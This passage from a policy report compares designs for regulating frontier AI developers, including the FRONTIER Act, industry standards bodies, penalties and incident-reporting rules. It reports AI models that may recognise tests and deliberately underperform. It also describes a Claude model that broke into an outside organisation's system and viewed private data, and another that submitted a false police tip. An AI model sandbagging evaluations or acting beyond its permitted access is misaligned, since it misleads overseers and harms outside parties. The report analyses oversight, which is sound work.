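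The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include the model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The bill sets no fixed limit on the risk, so a very useful model could lawfully be more dangerous than a less useful one.

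An IVO would report at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion on the developer's response. Sending the report to both at once prevents a developer from negotiating over the findings before the government sees them.

The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report faults, but the bill would also protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher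 standard than in most civil cases.

IVOs could not fine anyone. They could choose whether to refer ordinary violations to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who had asked to receive such cases. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

An attorney general could ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. A company that only just qualified for the top tier would average about $4.6 million in revenue a day, so the maximum penalty for one continuing violation would be more than a fifth of its revenue. For a company with ten times the revenue, it would be about 2%. The penalties apply to offences such as refusing an IVO access or misleading the department. The bill does not clearly penalise a developer for rejecting a recommended repair,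 although the department must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

The emergency powers are much stronger. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, if necessary without warning the developer first. This provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within another 30. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

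Until there was a final order, courts could intervene only on constitutional claims, so a model could be out of use for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. But the bill would make this procedure the government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer improvise on that ground, as they did in mid-2026.

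### The change on state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, the reporting of safety incidents and disclosure about catastrophic risks. According to Trahan's office, the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

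On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that reverses much of this, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The new version uses "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". The answer may not be obvious if, for example, a state requires fewer audits but faster reporting than federal law.

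The first version offered developers a single set of rules in these areas in return for outside assessment. Under the revision, they would have to accept the assessment and might still face stricter rules in some states.

### A federal agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a government agency to decide whether a model can be released, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his agency could block releases from the day it starts work, while Hassabis's body would begin with voluntary reviews. Both men want to regulate only the few models that could cause a catastrophe. Amodei's company is nevertheless helping to set up the industry's own authority, perhaps because it can start sooner than an agency that needs an act of Congress.

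Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have introduced a similar but narrower bill. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

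The bill would go well beyond present policy. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to create a voluntary system that gives the government access to new models for up to 30 days, and explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who is covered | Who tests | Sanction | Who hears appeals | Where cases go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers whose models reach set benchmarks; voluntary at first | The body, with federal agencies and National Laboratories | Later, no release in the US | Not specified | Not specified |
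| Google's "FARO" | Frontier developers, including foreign ones | Eventually, each country for its own companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bessent plan | Frontier developers | Presumably the new regulator | Not reported | Presumably the SEC | Presumably the SEC |
| Thomas's SRO | Anyone maintaining a model trained with 10^26 operations or more; foreign firms have no vote | SRO staff | Extra testing or monitoring by the SRO; fines or suspension by the agency | SRO board, then the agency, then a federal court | The supervising agency |
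| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | No government role planned |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | An internal team and an external auditor | None | Nobody | The company's own board committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations; only the largest need an IVO | A licensed IVO | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | For emergency orders, the Commerce Department, then federal courts | Attorneys general; the Commerce Secretary in emergencies |
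| Amodei's agency | Developers of the most powerful models | The agency | Blocked release | Presumably federal courts | The agency decides cases itself |

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these designs had become law by early December. The plan linked to Bessent was under White House review in July, but the administration's main public step since then has been the voluntary accord. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a December vote on a package that could include it. Instead, Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. These include the new treatment of state law, as well as disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

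Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, having won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. This makes Trahan's version more likely to advance than the original. But overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so a law on frontier AI will need either President Trump's signature or a substantial number of Republican votes.

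The Democrats have not settled who will write it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Lau and colleagues suggest that states may move faster. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave states free to go further than Congress.

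The accord's first deadline falls before the new Congress meets, so legislators may know whether all six companies have hired an auditor before they decide whether to require one by law.

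## Testing the designs against frontier AI

Self-regulation has worked best in industries with a few large members, violations that inspectors could recognise and a shared fear of accidents. It has also needed a gatekeeper that could shut offenders out, a top penalty that the SRO could use in practice, and a capable agency supporting it. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

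### A small group with gaps

Only a few companies train models above 10^26 operations, so their chief executives could meet in one room, as the heads of the nuclear utilities do every year. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on safety and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Li (2026) writes in a Chinese-language report for the news site Wallstreetcn that the planners of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI do not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round. A member that delayed a model for safety reasons could lose customers to these outsiders.

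The group is also hard to define. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a developer can make up for less training by letting a model work longer on each question, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best. A capability that needs 10^26 operations of training in one design may need only 10^24 in another, a hundredth of the usual threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who otherwise praises the bill, wants Congress to let them lower it too. He also points to a gap in the top tier, which covers only companies with both high revenue and high spending. A research company that had spent well over $10 billion but sold nothing would not need an independent verification organisation (IVO).

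### What inspectors can measure

FINRA could cite a turnover rate when it accused a broker of churning, but there is no accepted numerical measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

The non-profit evaluator METR has come closest to doing an inspector's job. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was light and based only on the company's internal report.

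A risk that is low because models have limited capabilities will not stay low for long if models keep improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based on much better access to internal data. It too found that the risk had been low, but it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If expert reviewers with that much access can only call a breach plausible, a disciplinary panel would struggle to prove one.

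Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges a model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Similarly, a broker who knew which accounts FINRA would examine could keep those accounts clean.

Tests can still find particular faults. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safety restrictions (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). But a test that finds no fault is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

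Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that scientists and rival companies can use it to develop standards. Companies have reasons to resist publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, but not from a supervising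 agency.

An SRO can enforce some rules without waiting for this science. A panel can already decide whether a developer finished a test, kept its logs, admitted inspectors and reported an incident on time, though following these rules would not prove that a model is safe.

### Shared fear and the race for customers

Developers seem to fear an accident that would hurt them all. Cotra writes that after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked real organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. In September, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

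Competition, however, pushes developers to be less careful. METR found in its November assessment that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Trout argues that a shared reputation may not be enough to make developers careful, because they are racing for market share, safety research costs money upfront while competitors share the benefits, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

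Trout proposes a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer like the one nuclear utilities share. The main difficulty is setting the premium. An insurer would have very few past AI accidents to base it on, and a premium that was too low would give developers little reason to change.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Serving a large model to millions of customers takes data centres, so the companies that rent out computing power could refuse to run a model that had not passed its tests. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found that 15 already have commercial technology to support them. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not too sophisticated. None was adequate against a well-resourced state that ran the model itself.

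Some gatekeepers also have a conflict of interest. Google develops frontier models and rents out computing power, so a rule might require it to cut off a competitor, or itself. Browser makers have the same problem with certificate authorities. For AI, a public agency should decide whether to refuse service, and cloud companies should only carry out its decision. That would also reduce the companies' antitrust risk.

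### Penalties compared with revenue

Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of its securities filing. That is about $185 million a day, or $68 billion a year at the same rate. The table compares some possible penalties with this revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The last row assumes that one new model accounts for 5% of the company's revenue.

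| Penalty | Amount | Compared with Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | Up to $1 million a day | 0.5% of a day's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day | 5.4% of a day's revenue |
| EU AI Act | Up to about $2 billion | About 11 days' revenue |
| Suspension of one new model for 30 days | About $277 million in lost sales | About 1.5 days' revenue |

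A fine would hurt more than these percentages of revenue suggest, because Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. Prosecutors might also find several violations at once, which could raise the total. Even so, a fixed fine matters less as a developer grows, and setting the fine as a share of revenue avoids this problem.

An SRO's threat to expel a leading developer would be hard to believe. If membership were required to sell frontier models, expulsion would take away tools that very many customers use. The Cato Institute essay notes that such a decision could put billions of dollars and years of research at stake. It proposes smaller steps, such as a provisional certificate with a deadline for fixing problems.

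Suspending a single model seems more practical. Customers could go back to the previous version, whereas customers of an expelled brokerage have to find a new broker. The government forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 in mid-2026, which shows that a model can be suspended.

### Whether the agency could do its part

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, is the obvious agency to supervise testing, but people in the industry doubt that it has enough money and expertise, ETV Bharat reports. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for it, according to King. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about 13 hours. At the $1 million salary that Thomas considers necessary for a good engineer, the whole sum would pay for 100 engineers.

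The body that tests the models will also need protection from spies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Some of its findings might be national security secrets, which FINRA examinations have never produced.

An SRO with enough money and security would still face the problem of political will. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened developers with the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. The FTC has opened an investigation into several signatories of the White House Accord, and its chairman sits on the administration's AI task force. Government threats could therefore make an SRO more lenient, because officials who want faster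 development might punish it for being too strict.

### A model released ten days early

Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size has to complete a 30-day test before releasing a model. A competitor launches a similar model, so the developer releases its own 20 days into the test. If the new model adds 5% to revenue, or about $9.2 million a day, releasing it ten days early brings in about $92 million.

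The table shows what would happen under each design. It leaves out the Google and Bessent versions of an SRO because too few of their enforcement terms are public.

| Design | Who finds out | Who can stop it | What it costs | Who hears the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, voluntary phase | The body | Nobody | Some prestige | Nobody, as there is no penalty |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory phase | The body | Presumably the federal government | The model's US sales while it is excluded | Not specified |
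| Thomas's SRO | The SRO's examiners | The supervising agency | Extra tests or monitoring; a fine or suspension if the agency considers the violation major | The SRO's board, then the agency, then a federal court |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Whoever runs the test | Nobody, unless customers or cloud companies refuse the model | Bad publicity, and perhaps membership | Not announced |
| White House Accord | The internal team and the external auditor | The company itself | Nothing | Nobody |
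| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The IVO or the annual auditor, possibly months later | The Commerce Secretary, but only if a catastrophe is imminent | Up to $10 million for ten days | A court decides on the penalty; the Commerce Department hears objections to an emergency order, then a federal court |
| Amodei's agency | The agency | The agency | Sales lost while the agency blocks the model; any fine is unspecified | Presumably a federal court |

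An early release is an easy violation to detect, because the release is public and the tester knows that the test is unfinished. But the tester may not be free to tell anyone. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers currently grant testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A law or membership contract should therefore give testers the right to report an early release.

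The accord would do the least. It states that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt its controls. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire), a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out that nobody can prove such a statement false.

The FRONTIER Act does not require a fixed test before release, so the developer would break the law only if its own published plan had promised to finish one. It could then be fined up to $10 million, which would still leave it about $82 million ahead in revenue. If the developer were certain to be caught and made to pay, a daily fine would have to exceed $9.2 million to remove the gain. If it thought it had an even chance of escaping the fine, the daily amount would have to be twice as high.

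The agency would not need to make this calculation for a suspension, because an order to withdraw the model until ten days after the test is complete would cost the developer roughly what it had gained. The more valuable the model, the more the suspension would cost. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the test would probably be over before anyone decided an appeal. If the model failed the test, the agency could keep it off the market.

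None of this works if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model. The agency would have to approve open-weight models before release.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Outsiders can easily see when a model is released, but the developer may be the only one able to notice what it does during internal work. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed such cases in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

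A more serious case took even longer to emerge. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's computer during a security exercise. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information. The developer had told the model it had no internet access, but somebody had set up the test environment wrongly. Anthropic discovered the attack months later and notified the organisation.

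The reporting rules discussed so far would probably not have covered the false tip. California requires the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the FRONTIER Act would require reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. A tip that went to spam is unlikely to count as either. A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident also gives the developer no reason to look for one.

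An SRO could instead require a report whenever a model acts on an outsider's system without permission, even if it causes no harm. Members would have, say, seven days to search the logs of every run with internet access. After finding such an action, they would have 72 hours to tell both the SRO and the outsider. Under these deadlines, the Philadelphia police would have heard within ten days. If the developer could not show that it had told the outsider, the SRO would do so automatically. If the developer had hidden the action, the SRO would also refer the case to the supervising agency.

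This rule would produce many reports of trivial incidents. Members could send the SRO a monthly list of the harmless ones, as long as they told the people affected on time. The SRO should punish late searches and concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves, or the developers that searched hardest would look the worst. The SRO could check that members were searching by planting a harmless incident in a member's logs and timing the response.

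Two existing plans come close to such a rule. The accord's internal controls cover models that gain unexpected access to computer systems, but the accord does not require companies to tell the victim. The Standards Authority plans to write rules on reporting incidents, according to Li, though it has not published any.

### Capture and the closed club

The companies that would pay for an AI standards body also have the most to gain from weak or self-serving standards. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities. Li reports concern that the Standards Authority could also become a barrier to entry for smaller developers, especially open-source developers with no say in its standards.

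Accounting standards offer a partly reassuring precedent. Gadinis describes how the accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it like a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

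The club opened up because it wanted something only a regulator could give. The Standards Authority may want antitrust protection or government contracts for its members, and Congress or an agency could make either conditional on independent governors and open membership. A public veto like the one in accounting would protect the board's quality without letting companies reject their critics, which Thomas's voting rule would allow.

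The Council on Foreign Relations would also split the funding by purpose. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model, and developers would pay for shared testing equipment. This keeps industry money out of the most sensitive decision while the industry still bears much of the cost.

### Foreign, open and internal models

An American SRO cannot inspect a developer in China. Thomas's rules for American companies that host or deploy foreign models should cover most business customers, but not someone who downloads an open-weight model. Ansari notes that retraining can remove such a model's safeguards. Strict rules at home could also push some users towards foreign or open models. An SRO can reduce the danger from its members' models, but other measures must address the remaining danger. International agreement might help eventually, although the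 Council on Foreign Relations expects allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of world standards.

Models that developers use only internally are easier to reach, because the law can oblige the developer to let inspectors in. Testing models only at release understates their importance, since the Opus 4.6 attack involved a model that had not yet been released. Critics complain that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal use, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied that the company needs the flexibility. Anthropic has also promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. That is a good start, but an SRO or a law could extend the promise to competitors and prevent a developer from withdrawing it.

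### One body or several

Under the Cato Institute's proposal, Congress would charter several specialised private bodies instead of a single FINRA-style body for AI. One for cyber security might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models the system covers and set minimum standards for testing. Each body's supervisor would already have expertise in its subject, and single-purpose models could avoid irrelevant tests.

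The proposal suits biological and cyber risks better than the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, which no existing agency specialises in. A general-purpose model would also have to satisfy several bodies, any of which might delay it. The essay warns that developers could shop around for the most lenient body, and proposes common minimum standards, cross-audits and published results to prevent this.

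The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would compete for developers' business. King argues that competition would reward skill and speed, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent assessor. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the IVO model, also favours competition but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

But a developer may also prefer an assessor that finds fewer faults. The threat of losing its licence is a strong deterrent to an assessor only if somebody discovers the faults it missed, which may take years when catastrophes are rare. The Commerce Department could remove much of the incentive to overlook faults, and keep the benefits of competition, by assigning IVOs to developers itself and giving more work to those that found the most genuine faults.

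Dividing the work would also help with the constitutional objections. Morgan's objection to how FINRA's officials are chosen would apply to an AI SRO that suspended models on its own authority, but it is much weaker against a private body that tests and reports while an agency issues the orders. The agency would need enough experts of its own to judge those reports quickly.

### Who speaks for the public

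Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Yet executives and officials negotiated the accord privately, and the planned Standards Authority has no public regulator above it. The public bears much of the risk and should have a way to challenge the decisions, although polls measure general attitudes and cannot settle technical questions.

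Public seats on the board, a public comment period for each rule and published reasons for each decision would help. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that people will not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. But an SRO with such a wide remit would probably do all of its work badly. Those subjects are better left to legislatures and other regulators, and the SRO's statute should not stop them from acting.

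### A design checklist

The last column rates how well the evidence supports each choice for frontier AI.

| Decision | What the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for every developer above a threshold that the agency sets and can move either way | Strong: voluntary schemes in securities and chemicals left out many firms |
| First rules | Duties that inspectors can check, such as finished tests, complete logs and prompt reports | Fairly strong: METR's reviews show how hard it is to measure the danger itself |
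| Board | A public majority, with a public veto over appointments and no industry veto | Moderate: Nasdaq and accounting show the danger of industry control |
| Inspectors | Permanent staff, or assessors whom the agency assigns, with a legal right of access | Moderate: it draws on nuclear power and accounting, and nobody has tried it in AI |
| Internal models | The same duties to test and report as for released models | Moderate: several known incidents happened during internal testing |
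| Fines | A share of revenue instead of a fixed amount | Strong: $1 million a day is about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue |
| Heaviest routine penalty | Suspension of one model, with expulsion as a last resort | Moderate: it follows from the arithmetic, but has hardly been tried |
| Coercive orders | The agency issues them and decides objections by a fixed deadline, followed by appeal to a court | Strong in the US while the courts disagree about private enforcement |
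| Incidents | A deadline for searching logs, then automatic notice to the people affected | Limited: it rests on a few cases |
| Shared liability | A mutual insurer for catastrophes, if it can set a sensible premium | Limited: the main precedent is nuclear power |
| Secrecy | The agency sees everything; the public sees results and reasons, after a delay if necessary | Moderate: outsiders uncovered the Nasdaq dealers' conduct from published prices |
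| Number of bodies | Specialists for biological and cyber risks, and one body for loss of control and common procedures | Weak: nobody has tested either arrangement |
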